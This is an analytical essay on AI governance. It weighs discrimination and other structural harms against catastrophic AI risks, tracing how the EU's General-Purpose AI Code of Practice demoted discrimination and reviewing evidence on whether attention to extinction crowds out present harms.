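A probability doesn't show who takes a risk and who would bear the loss. Suppose two projects each have a 10% chance of losing $1 billion. In the first, investors who know the odds risk their own money. In the second, a company takes the risk and strangers would bear the loss. The expected harm is the same, but only the company has a reason to take more risk than it would if it had to pay, and only the strangers can complain that someone has gambled with what belongs to them.

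The gap isn't necessarily unjust. Airline passengers are highly vulnerable to a crash, and nobody expects them to inspect the engines. The researchers point out that aviation has compulsory standards, inspectors and liability for accidents, which give the people responsible strong reasons to be careful. They describe comparable arrangements for AI as "nascent or absent". That is a little too sweeping, since the Platform Work Directive gives couriers some rights of this kind, at least on paper, but the description fits what happened to the Dutch parents.

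Experts disagreed more about responsibility when the harm was structural. One argued that a company selling chatbots is no more responsible for lost jobs in call centres than a maker of solar panels is for lost jobs in coal mines. On this view, the duty falls on the employers who adopt the technology, and on governments and unions. The survey can't settle the question because its single rating combined who ought to act, who is able to act and who causes the harm. The researchers think that disagreements about vulnerability are mostly factual, while those about responsibility are mostly moral and would remain even with better data.

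Whether structural harms and catastrophic risks are analysed with the same methods affects which institution should deal with each. A developer's safety team can't stop its own employer from dominating the market. The study's website, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that such problems may also need competition policy and labour protections. So even if structural and catastrophic risks belong on the same severity scale, the people best able to reduce them may work in different organisations.

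The ratings are less helpful for showing who is vulnerable within the general public. When biased software refuses one applicant a loan and gives it to another, the survey puts both in the same group. One expert objected that a rejected applicant is more vulnerable than the bank and asked for a separate category for people subject to AI decisions. Even that category would be too broad to show that the Dutch affair harmed foreign applicants and the poorest families most.

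## How discrimination lost its place in the EU code for advanced AI

Experts in the MIT survey rated discrimination and biological weapons on the same scale, and the European Union also grouped the two for a few months. The November 2024 draft of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice required developers of the most advanced AI to treat large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The final Code of July 2025 requires them to consider discrimination but allows them to conclude that it is not a systemic risk.

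The Code is a guide to part of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks) pose a systemic risk. It presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Georgetown University research centre CSET (2025) explains that regulators will presume that a company following it also complies with the Act, which is a strong reason to sign. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed by August 2025, xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had refused. Meta still has to assess systemic risks and show in another way that it complies.

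### Four versions in eight months

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code for the European Commission and released three drafts for comment. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, the automation of AI research, large-scale manipulation, and large-scale illegal discrimination.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* followed in December. It made automated research part of loss of control, and it kept discrimination only where it came from a model's own tendencies rather than deliberate misuse. In its two examples, automated decisions about important matters might discriminate against large numbers of people, or one model might pass its bias on to many products built on it. The second example is the problem of the ten employers who all use the same hiring tool.

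In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025), Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and the other drafters moved discrimination from the main list of risks to a separate list "for potential consideration". They said the risks they had removed from the main list were serious, but thought other laws or other parts of the AI Act could deal with them better.

| | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
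|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that every signatory must assess | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Discrimination | One of the 6 | One of the 5, in a narrower form | For potential consideration | An example to draw on |
| Concentration of power | Not named | Not named | Not named | An example to draw on |
| Human agency | A further risk to consider | A further risk to consider | Not named | Not named |

Under the final text, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company always has to analyse four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also has to list other possible risks, using the Code's examples, and analyse those that fit the Code's description of a systemic risk. If the company finds that discrimination fits, it has to estimate the probability and severity of that risk and decide what level is acceptable, much as it would for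 a cyberattack.

Discrimination therefore became slightly more prominent again between March and July, when concentration of power also appeared for the first time. Human agency, the closest the drafts came to covering workers' control over their work, did not return.

### A risk specific to the most advanced models

The AI Act defines systemic risk by three conditions. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread widely through the products that use the model.

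Discrimination can easily meet the last two conditions, but the first is harder to meet because software doesn't have to be advanced to discriminate. The Dutch tax authority's risk model, for example, compared a few dozen indicators and was far simpler than a frontier AI system. By contrast, a model that could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon would be dangerous because of a capability that weaker models lack.

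The hiring tool shows how much depends on the word "specific". The original tool screened 1 million applicants a year and wrongly rejected 6,000 members of one ethnic group. Suppose a new tool uses one of the most advanced models and has the same three-point gap, but can also interview applicants, so employers use it for 20 million people. The number of extra rejections becomes

20,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.03 = 120,000 a year

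On a narrow reading, none of this is specific to the new model's capabilities, since the old tool treated each applicant just as badly. On a wider reading, 114,000 of the rejections are, because employers would not have given the work to a less capable model. (This assumes that human recruiters would have treated these applicants fairly, which they might not have.)

The drafters seem to have changed their minds about how to apply the definition, as the Act did not change between December 2024 and the following March. In December, discrimination was one of their five main risks, and "specific to high-impact capabilities" was among the considerations they had used to choose them. In March, they said they had sharpened the list to focus on risks specific to those capabilities, and discrimination was no longer on it.

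Eight politicians who had negotiated the Act objected in their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues, 2025). They argued that the drafters had confused the question of which models pose a systemic risk with the question of which risks their developers must assess. In their view, capabilities matter only for the first question, and once a model qualifies, its developer must assess every systemic risk it may pose, including risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

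The politicians called the law "crystal clear" on this point, which is an exaggeration. The definition applies the capability test to the risk as well as to the model, and their letter quotes the words about fundamental rights but omits those about capabilities. They do have good evidence of what lawmakers intended, because Recital 110, part of the Act's introduction, gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk. But recitals help courts to interpret a law and don't create duties by themselves, so a court could reasonably decide either way.

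Some evidence also suggests that greater capability can make discrimination worse. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), an analysis by a digital rights group, cites research in which larger models understood African American English better but could also be more prejudiced against it. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that bias shrinks as capability grows, though a finding about one dialect can't show that it generally increases.

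### Slow harms in the first and final versions

Under the first draft, a systemic risk could develop gradually or suddenly. It could combine low impact with high probability, or high impact with low probability, and it could have no clear actor behind it. The risk from the hiring tool is gradual, low-impact and highly probable, with no clear actor behind it, and none of these features counted against treating it as systemic.

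From the second draft onwards, the drafters listed features that make a risk more likely to count as systemic, including speed and irreversibility. The final Code separates three essential characteristics, which come from the Act's definition, from six that merely contribute. Here is how they might apply to a biased hiring tool that many employers use:

| Characteristic | Status in the Code | Biased hiring tool |
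|---|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | Essential | Disputed |
| Significant impact on the EU market | Essential | Yes, with enough employers |
| Can spread through other products | Essential | Yes, if they use the same model |
| Grows with capabilities | Contributing | Disputed |
| Grows with the number of users | Contributing | Yes |
| Happens fast | Contributing | No |
| Sets off other risks | Contributing | Perhaps |
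| Hard to reverse | Contributing | The software can be corrected, but a lost career may not be recoverable |
| A few actors or events can cause it | Contributing | Yes, one developer's choices could be enough |

The new list favours sudden disasters. Gradual disempowerment would also do badly on speed, although Kulveit and colleagues consider it an existential catastrophe. But speed is only a contributing factor, and the hiring tool does reasonably well on the others. A company that wanted to leave out discrimination would have a much better excuse in the first row than in the sixth.

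The first row is less of a problem for concentration of power. A plotter who needs AI that is better than everyone else's at strategy or hacking needs high-impact capabilities by definition. So it is odd that this risk appears in the Code only as an example, especially as the experts in the MIT survey placed it near the top.

### Who is in a position to deal with bias

The drafters argued for a short list of risks partly because they had written the safety chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Estimates suggested, however, that hundreds of models could pass the threshold of 10^25 calculations within a few years. The drafters wanted the Commission to update the threshold and to enforce the rules only for risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. If risks that ordinary models share also counted, it would be hard to explain why only a few large developers should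 have to assess them.

The same model may summarise reports for one customer and rank job applicants for another, so a laboratory test of the model may not predict how the hiring tool will treat people. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, raised two related concerns in its *EU AI Act* comments on the first draft. It worried that the listed categories would absorb a lot of effort, leaving too few resources for risks with better evidence, and that those risks would be handled only at the level of the model, without regard to context. Putting discrimination back on the list would not address the second concern.

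Civil-society groups reply that developers know things their customers don't. In *Civil society’s urgent warning*, the 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and others complain that the third draft shifted responsibility to the businesses that build products on a model. CDT adds that the draft required developers to document how they looked for bias in their training data, but not to share that information with those businesses. The maker of a hiring tool, for example, would then be responsible for bias it had not caused and could not easily trace.

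A company that builds a hiring tool on a model could still measure the bias in the tool's decisions, and often reduce it. But if 50 companies build hiring tools on the same model, each has to find and correct the same fault, whereas the model's developer might be able to correct it once.

The groups also point out that outside assessors would check only the risks that a developer chose to identify. An assessor could approve a thorough study of cyberattacks without asking why there was no study of discrimination. The drafters also could not rely on companies to fill the gap voluntarily. According to the letter, only one of the company safety frameworks that the drafters cited seriously tried to address human rights and child sexual abuse material.

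Some critics suspected political pressure. Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators, said he thought there was pressure from the United States, where the Trump administration opposed European technology rules (Meyer, 2025, *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*). The civil-society groups feared that the drafters were shortening the Code to attract more signatures. Neither claim is supported by evidence of how the drafters decided, and even if both were true, critics would still need to answer the legal argument for the shorter list.

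### High-risk rules that have not started

The drafters' claim that other rules could handle discrimination better depends heavily on the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses. These cover AI for recruiting and managing workers, assessing credit, and deciding on public benefits, among other things. Makers of these systems have to manage risks to fundamental rights and check their data for bias. These duties depend on what the system is for, so they apply to simple hiring tools as well as advanced ones.

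The Act defines risk throughout as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. This definition covers both a biased hiring tool and a model that helps to make weapons, but the Act imposes different duties for each, usually on different companies.

Some users of high-risk systems must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, a form of hazard analysis, before they start. They have to describe how they will use the system, whom it may affect, how it could harm them, and what they will do if it does, including how people can complain.

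As CDT points out, the requirement applies only to public authorities and some private organisations, such as those providing public services. A tax authority that used AI to select benefit claims for checks would normally have to do an assessment, but an ordinary private employer with a biased hiring tool would not, even though recruitment is on the high-risk list. The assessment could also miss a harsh rule outside the software, as could an audit of the Dutch risk model.

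None of these rules applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out the current dates:

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025 |
| Commission can fine those developers | Since 2 August 2026 |
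| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | From 2 August 2028 |

For 16 months, the Commission can fine a developer that ignores the danger of biological weapons, while the maker of a hiring tool has no duty under the high-risk rules to look for bias. The gap may last longer for existing products, because the rules cover a system already on the market when they start only if its design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities face a separate requirement. A company could sell a biased hiring tool in November 2027 and never have to meet the new requirements if it did not significantly change the design.

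Discrimination in hiring is already illegal in the EU, and data protection law also applies to biased software; the Dutch regulator has fined the country's tax authority under it. But the code lacks a duty to look for bias before it harms anyone. Without that duty, a rejected applicant may have to suspect discrimination and bring a complaint with little idea of how the software works.

The delay happened because technical standards were late and some countries had not set up the authorities to enforce the rules. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the amendment also lets companies that make or use any kind of AI process sensitive data, where strictly necessary, to detect and correct bias. Previously, only makers of high-risk systems could do this. An employer that wants to measure the gap in its hiring tool needs to know which group each applicant belongs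 to, so the change removes an obstacle to bias testing.

Some lawyers think the high-risk rules should be weaker when they take effect. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only postponed the problem. The new dates are fixed and don't depend on the standards being ready, but lawmakers have already postponed the rules once. The drafters' case for a short list was stronger in March 2025 than it is today, because they could then reasonably expect the high-risk rules to start within a year and a half.

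### Platforms that already have to assess discrimination

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, takes the approach that Benifei and his colleagues wanted for AI. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. These risks don't have to come from advanced technology.

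This law covers few AI developers directly. As CDT explains, it would apply only to a developer that also runs a very large platform or search engine, and the assessment would cover that service, not every product that uses the model.

The first round of reports was also disappointing. An initial analysis cited by CDT found that platforms had concentrated on risks created by their users and neglected those created by the design of their services, including their algorithms. For example, a platform might count the sexist posts it had removed without checking whether its own software showed advertisements for well-paid jobs mainly to men. Later reports may be better, but the first ones suggest that companies can meet a broad duty to assess discrimination while avoiding the structural part.

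The same could happen if the Code required every developer to assess discrimination. CSET notes that developers set their own acceptable levels of risk and have to publish only summaries of their reports, and only under limited conditions. A vague paragraph about fairness could satisfy the requirement, and outsiders would probably never see it.

A more specific duty would be harder to evade. The Commission could give every developer the same 10,000 pairs of CVs, with the two CVs in each pair identical except for names that suggest different ethnic groups, and publish how often each model preferred one group to the other. The test would miss bias that appears only in a particular employer's software, but it would easily detect a three-point gap, and nobody would have to decide first whether the gap was specific to high-impact capabilities.

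## Whether attention to catastrophe crowds out present harms

The dispute over how the EU's Code treats discrimination was partly about where companies put their effort, because a company that concentrates on the four compulsory risks may have little time for anything else. Critics of research on AI catastrophe make the same complaint about governments, donors and the public. They often add that this research uses methods that can't detect structural harms.

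The two objections are independent. If the methods can't detect structural harms, doubling everyone's budget won't help. But even with excellent methods, the Dutch parents would still have to wait if catastrophe took up too much attention. People can largely settle the first objection by argument because it concerns definitions and tools, while the second needs evidence about what institutions study and fund.

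### Hazards and the people in their way

Cremer and Kemp, who both worked at university institutes that study existential risk, made the first objection from inside the field in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argue that the field's main texts begin with a short list of hazards, such as engineered pandemics, advanced AI and asteroids, and examine whether each could kill everyone. Researchers who study climate change and natural disasters also ask who is exposed to a hazard, how vulnerable those people are, and whether the response might do further damage.

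Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, write most of this as a formula, in which risk is hazard × exposure × vulnerability. Here is an invented example about a new virus:

| | Office staff | Cleaners |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an outbreak in any year (hazard) | 1% | 1% |
| Share who catch the virus (exposure) | 10% | 40% |
| Share of those infected who die (vulnerability) | 0.5% | 1% |
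| Expected deaths per year per 100,000 people | 0.5 | 4 |

The cleaners' risk is eight times as high as the other group's because they can't work from home and have worse health to begin with. An analysis of the hazard alone would show both groups in equal danger. Sick pay that halved infections among cleaners would save as many cleaners as halving the chance of an outbreak.

So a catastrophe model can include structural conditions if its designers choose. Cremer and Kemp also reject the usual division between direct risks and indirect "risk factors", because nobody understands society well enough to draw the line. They would ask how much any process raises the overall chance of extinction in the world as it is. Inequality could then matter a lot, but only for its contribution to disaster. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis has the same limit.

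Cremer and Kemp's other main criticism is of the values built into the definition of existential risk. In Nick Bostrom's influential version, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches "technological maturity", roughly the greatest control over nature that is physically possible. By this definition, a billion years of peaceful and equal life without much new technology is an existential catastrophe, as is a nuclear war that kills everyone. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. They call the outlook behind the definition the techno-utopian approach, and trace it to longtermism, the hope of improving on human biology, and the view that morality means maximising total wellbeing.

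These values can overwhelm everything else in a calculation of expected harm. One of the lower estimates that Cremer and Kemp cite for the number of future people is 10^16, assuming that humanity never leaves Earth. Suppose a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. The expected benefit is

10^16 × 10^−12 = 10,000 lives

although nobody could ever find out whether the project had done anything. A reform that would certainly save 1,000 people from factory smoke comes a distant second. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, and Cremer and Kemp suggest ignoring dangers that fall below some threshold of plausibility.

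They also worry that preventing catastrophe can itself concentrate power. The threat of sudden nuclear war, for example, was the reason for giving the US president sole authority to order a nuclear attack. They cite a study in which countries whose governments used more emergency powers after natural disasters had more deaths, even allowing for the size of the disaster. This is only a correlation, and badly run countries may be more likely both to use emergency powers and to have more deaths. But a risk model that leaves out the response to a catastrophic risk would miss the possibility that the response itself does harm.

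Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the study of what causes catastrophes from the ethics of how societies should be organised, now and in the future, rather than use a single method for injustice and extinction. On their view, an analyst can investigate whether the cleaners' working conditions would worsen a pandemic without first deciding whether those conditions are unjust. The question of injustice belongs to a different kind of inquiry, in which they want the public to have much more say.

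Much of the criticism about values doesn't apply to the AI risk models built for weapons and cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues measure the cost of ransomware in dollars, and their calculation doesn't depend on future generations or technological maturity. The criticism about hazards fits better, because a total in dollars ignores vulnerability, and a hospital that loses $2 million may suffer much more than a bank that loses the same amount.

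### What the paper's critics said

The paper caused a dispute among effective altruists, whose movement tries to do as much good as possible and funds much of the research on existential risk. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, an online discussion of the paper, one reader complained that it attacked too many things at once and often asserted conclusions without arguing for them.

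This reader's best example concerns the recommendation, made by many writers on existential risk, to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp find it unclear why this would be easier than a simple ban. The reader thought they had ignored the case for this approach, and was surprised that none of their more than 20 reviewers had supplied it. A ban on a profitable technology is hard to enforce worldwide, whereas one country can pay for better vaccines by itself. Cremer and Kemp do have a precedent in the 1976 treaty against using the weather as a weapon, which seems to have discouraged further research, though weather weapons were never as lucrative as AI.

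Another commenter in the discussion responded to the remark that people who value freedom or equality might not mind a future without industry. The commenter associated such a future with the deaths of nearly half of all children and considered it abhorrent. By Galtung's definition, those deaths would count as structural violence if people had given up the means to prevent them. Someone who cares about structural harm therefore has a reason to want some technological progress.

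Another reply is that people with ordinary values would reach similar priorities. Someone might want 8 billion unmodified humans to live on Earth for another 100,000 years, but give each future person only 1% of the weight of a living one. If people live for 80 years, there would be 1,250 more generations, or 10 trillion people. At 1% each, they would count as much as 100 billion living people, more than 12 times the present population, so this person would still have a strong reason to worry about extinction. The reply weakens the claim that only techno-utopians would put extinction first, but it depends on counting people who might never exist.

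These replies mostly don't address the criticism of hazard lists. That criticism would also be the easiest to act on, because climate science already has an alternative.

### The distraction argument

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, replied within days. They agreed with a few of the letter's recommendations, such as labelling AI-generated content, but objected that it steered the debate towards imaginary superhuman minds. They wanted regulators to deal with harms that companies were already causing, including worker exploitation, data theft, the rapid spread of synthetic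 media and the concentration of power.

Jecker and colleagues make a similar case in a medical ethics journal, arguing that predictions of extinction get more weight than the evidence supports because they make headlines. They also see a conflict of interest when the discussion is led by technology executives, whose companies profit from AI. But they still want people to take extinction seriously alongside other problems.

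Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) give the most careful criticism of this argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Drawing on newspaper articles and blog posts, they reconstruct it as two premises, that talk of extinction has four effects and that these effects distract people from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would be a distraction.

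| Claimed effect | Main reply |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation |
| Executives dominate policy debates and ask to regulate themselves | Executives are powerful in every industry, and usually play risks down |
| Companies steer the debate towards the future | Google took an image generator offline because of its biased and inaccurate pictures |
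| Politicians write laws about future AI | California's governor signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

On the second premise, they reply that attention isn't a fixed quantity. A newspaper reader who becomes worried about extinction may start reading about biased software too.

The first reply is convincing, but the next two are weaker. Tobacco companies did usually play risks down, and critics suspect that AI companies play down current complaints by talking about a distant disaster instead. Google's decision followed public embarrassment, so it shows that a company will respond to a scandal, but it is weak evidence of which subjects companies raise voluntarily.

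The fourth reply is out of date. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a different law on catastrophic risk from the largest AI models in September 2025. Swoboda and colleagues also cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The revocation doesn't support the distraction argument, though, because it also removed the order's rules on dangerous models. Concern about catastrophe can hardly be why the parts about bias disappeared.

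One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an obvious interest in the conclusion, but the paper does concede that some trade-offs are real. A company with one team of engineers, for example, may have to choose between removing bias from its training data and adding a measure against loss of control. Swoboda and colleagues show that critics haven't proved their case, but not that it is false, because evidence that attention to bias has grown doesn't establish how much it would have grown if nobody had mentioned extinction.

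Some people who warn about extinction openly rank it above present harms. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) quotes Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute. Asked about harms such as biometric surveillance, he answered that other issues would cease to matter once everyone was extinct. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called machines that become cleverer than people a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Researchers on discrimination understandably find this dismissive. But someone can believe that one problem is worse than another without taking anything away from the second, just as a cancer charity doesn't usually harm people with asthma.

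### Readers and headlines

If the distraction argument is right, people who read frightening stories about extinction should become less worried about bias or unemployment. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, while others saw headlines about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. They then compared how worried the groups were about each kind of risk.

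According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more afraid of catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present problems, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. Participants remained much more concerned about these problems than about catastrophe. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, which holds that people can worry about only one risk at a time.

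The survey experiment can't settle what institutions do, for at least three reasons. A survey participant can worry about two things at once, whereas a regulator with 100 inspectors who sends 60 to look for weapons risks has 40 left for everything else. The researchers also chose the headlines, so the experiment can't detect whether editors drop articles about benefit claimants to make room for ones about extinction. Finally, the people who write AI laws have spent years in meetings with companies, campaigners and scientists, which is a very different influence from a few headlines.

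A later study did make people choose. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, to find out which would best persuade them to do something like sign a petition. There were three messages on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, and each question showed four messages chosen at random and asked for the most and the least compelling. A message therefore appeared about

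1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18 = 3,500 times

This method prevents people from rating everything as very important. But it only compares the messages with one another, so a message can come last even if most people find it fairly persuasive.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and existential risk did worst overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth out of six. This suggests that concern about catastrophe isn't crowding out concern about job losses among the American public. If anything, people who warn about extinction have trouble getting the public's attention.

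The result is less encouraging for structural harms than it first appears. Participants also often picked messages about inequality as the least persuasive, and none of the six themes was bias. In focus groups, people cared a lot about losing their jobs but rarely saw this as a political matter. They thought it was up to them to retrain, much as Sandy was left to solve a structural problem alone.

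Trippenbach and colleagues recommend talking about jobs and children because this could create support for rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. The two lead authors are worried about extinction and work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand action on AI. Their approach uses present harms to help draw attention to catastrophe, whereas critics fear that catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. Whether workers would benefit depends on the rules that follow. For example, a law that only required tests for biological weapons would not help people who had petitioned about redundancies.

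### What researchers publish

Conferences have limited space, so they are a better place than surveys to look for crowding out. Silva and Serena Oduro used AI models to sort 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. The models classified each paper, based on its title and abstract, as mainly about AI safety, AI ethics or something else. "Safety" meant aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems, and "ethics" meant harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

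| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Ethics papers that focus on race | 17 (0.24%) | 69 (0.34%) |

Ethics research didn't shrink as safety research grew greatly, and even the small share of papers about race rose slightly. Any space that safety research took came mostly from papers on neither subject. The share of ethics papers did fall at the general machine learning and language conferences, to 4.2% by 2025. Most engineers present their work at those conferences, so the decline there could matter more than one would expect from the total.

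Of the 2,182 safety papers in the study, eight mentioned race in the abstract and none named Black communities. Silva argues that the line between "catastrophe" and "bias" depends on who suffers the harm rather than how severe it is.

Part of this result follows from the definitions. The models were instructed to classify a paper on social bias in language models as ethics unless it treated bias mainly as a safety problem for advanced AI. A paper about racist chatbots would therefore usually be excluded from the safety papers before their topics were counted. Silva acknowledges this and adds other tests, such as where papers on race appear. More than half of them appeared at three ethics conferences that publish 2.5% of all the papers. The abstracts also can't show what researchers discuss only in the body of a paper. Such work is uncommon in ethics too, where only 77 of 4,226 papers named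 Black communities.

Another of Silva's figures casts doubt on the idea that catastrophe now dominates the field. Only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3%, dealt with the subjects Silva groups as catastrophic risk: control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations, and biological risk. Nearly three-quarters were about how models work inside, how to attack them, and how to train them to behave as intended. If research on catastrophe were crowding out research on discrimination, we would expect to see a lot of it, but these conferences had less than half as much research on catastrophic risk as research naming Black communities.

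There are two reasons to be cautious about the 28. Safety researchers often publish on company websites and blogs instead of at conferences, perhaps especially when the work is on dangerous capabilities. Funders may also pay for research on how models work because they fear catastrophe, even if the abstract never mentions it, so that fear could still influence which projects get money. But the research itself is general, and a method that reveals why a model gave an answer could help someone auditing a hiring tool as much as someone looking for signs of deception.

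The same study supports the first objection, about methods, better. About 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements of models. Only 1.1% studied people, 0.8% drew on systems in use, and 0.4% audited one. Ethics papers did these things roughly six to twelve times as often, but still not often. No automated test of a model would have revealed the Dutch repayment rule, or that a warehouse worker has nobody independent to appeal to.

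In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) asked whether AI ethics and AI safety research discuss each other's concerns. They collected 3,555 papers, half from ethics conferences and half from safety research. They used an AI model to score each paper on how seriously it dealt with the other field and how far it combined the two, and classed the 95.4% that scored low on both as disengaged. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 placed the two sets of concerns side by side without much discussion, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 mainly attacked the other side. Attacks were about four times as common in ethics as in safety.

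Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the disagreement, but their scores can't show whether a paper's writers refused to deal with it or it was irrelevant to their topic. A paper about a faster way to detect bias in credit scores doesn't need to discuss loss of control. The human check was also not fully independent. The researchers scored 272 papers, and their scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Where the scores differed, they read the model's reasons and sometimes changed their minds, which raised the final agreement.

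The 95.4% therefore mostly reflects how little the two fields engage with each other, which doesn't mean they compete. That lack of engagement can still do harm. Some methods for stopping language models from producing abuse also make them treat marginalised groups worse, for instance by marking ordinary African American English as offensive. A safety team that never reads research on discrimination could cause a structural harm while preventing another kind. This risk is a stronger argument for the two fields to work together than any general appeal for them to get along.

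### Following the money

Crowding out would be easiest to prove among donors, because a dollar spent on one grant is not available for another. Cremer and Kemp found that by December 2021 the foundation Open Philanthropy had given $196 million to work on potential risks from AI, not all of it for work on extinction, and another $99 million to work on pandemics and biological weapons. Groups that work on biased software have received much less. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against such software, $570,000 over five years.

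But the smaller sums for work on present harms grew after extinction became front-page news. In August 2023 Ford gave the same group $1.33 million over three years, raising Ford's yearly support from about $114,000 to $443,000. Support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects on society. Some of these grants may have been planned long before, and nobody knows what the foundations would have given otherwise. Still, the increases are hard to reconcile with the idea that donors had already lost interest in present harms.

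Money for catastrophe research may be coming at the expense of causes outside AI. Jecker and colleagues point out that the philosopher William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, accepts that longtermism can mean moving resources away from people who are poor today. A donor who decides to fund extinction prevention might otherwise have bought mosquito nets rather than paid for an audit of hiring software. If so, the people who lose are victims of structural violence in Galtung's sense, and comparing budgets for AI ethics and AI safety will not reveal their loss.

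Concentrated funding can also influence research even when no grant is made. Cremer and Kemp reported that senior colleagues had urged them not to publish, for fear of offending donors. Several funders, including Open Philanthropy, replied publicly that they would not hold such criticism against anyone, and some offered to fund more of it. Cremer and Kemp did not know whether the fears were justified. A young researcher might reasonably stay quiet anyway, because misjudging a donor's tolerance could end their career. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the influence of funding among the questions that still need research.

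### Institutions that narrowed their remit

Companies' safety rules give more direct evidence of neglect. As Silva points out, most published frameworks set a threshold at which the company must act on weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, but no such threshold for discrimination. Nvidia's framework, however, covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends serious cases to an ethics committee, and Cohere's includes discriminatory results from ordinary use. One procedure can therefore cover both kinds of harm. The other companies may have left discrimination out for a reason other than their focus on catastrophe, such as avoiding a promise that customers could easily check.

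The clearest case of a public body giving up work on bias is the UK's AI Safety Institute. When the government set it up in November 2023, it said the institute would examine everything from social harms such as bias to the loss of human control. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would concentrate on serious security risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

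This only partly fits the critics' prediction, because the government took up fraud and child abuse, which are also present harms, when it dropped bias. It favoured security over fairness rather than distant harms over present ones. Politics may explain the choice better than competition for attention. The new American administration was hostile to work on bias, and days before the decision Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign an international declaration on inclusive AI. No public evidence shows how much either fact influenced the decision.

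It also matters whether anyone else took over the work. Britain's equality and data protection regulators can both act against discriminatory software. If they received the money and technical staff to test advanced models, people whom such software treats unfairly may have lost nothing. Otherwise, the British government's most capable team of AI testers stopped looking for bias and nobody replaced it. Parliament could find out by asking all three bodies how many people they had testing AI systems for discrimination before February 2025, and how many they have now.
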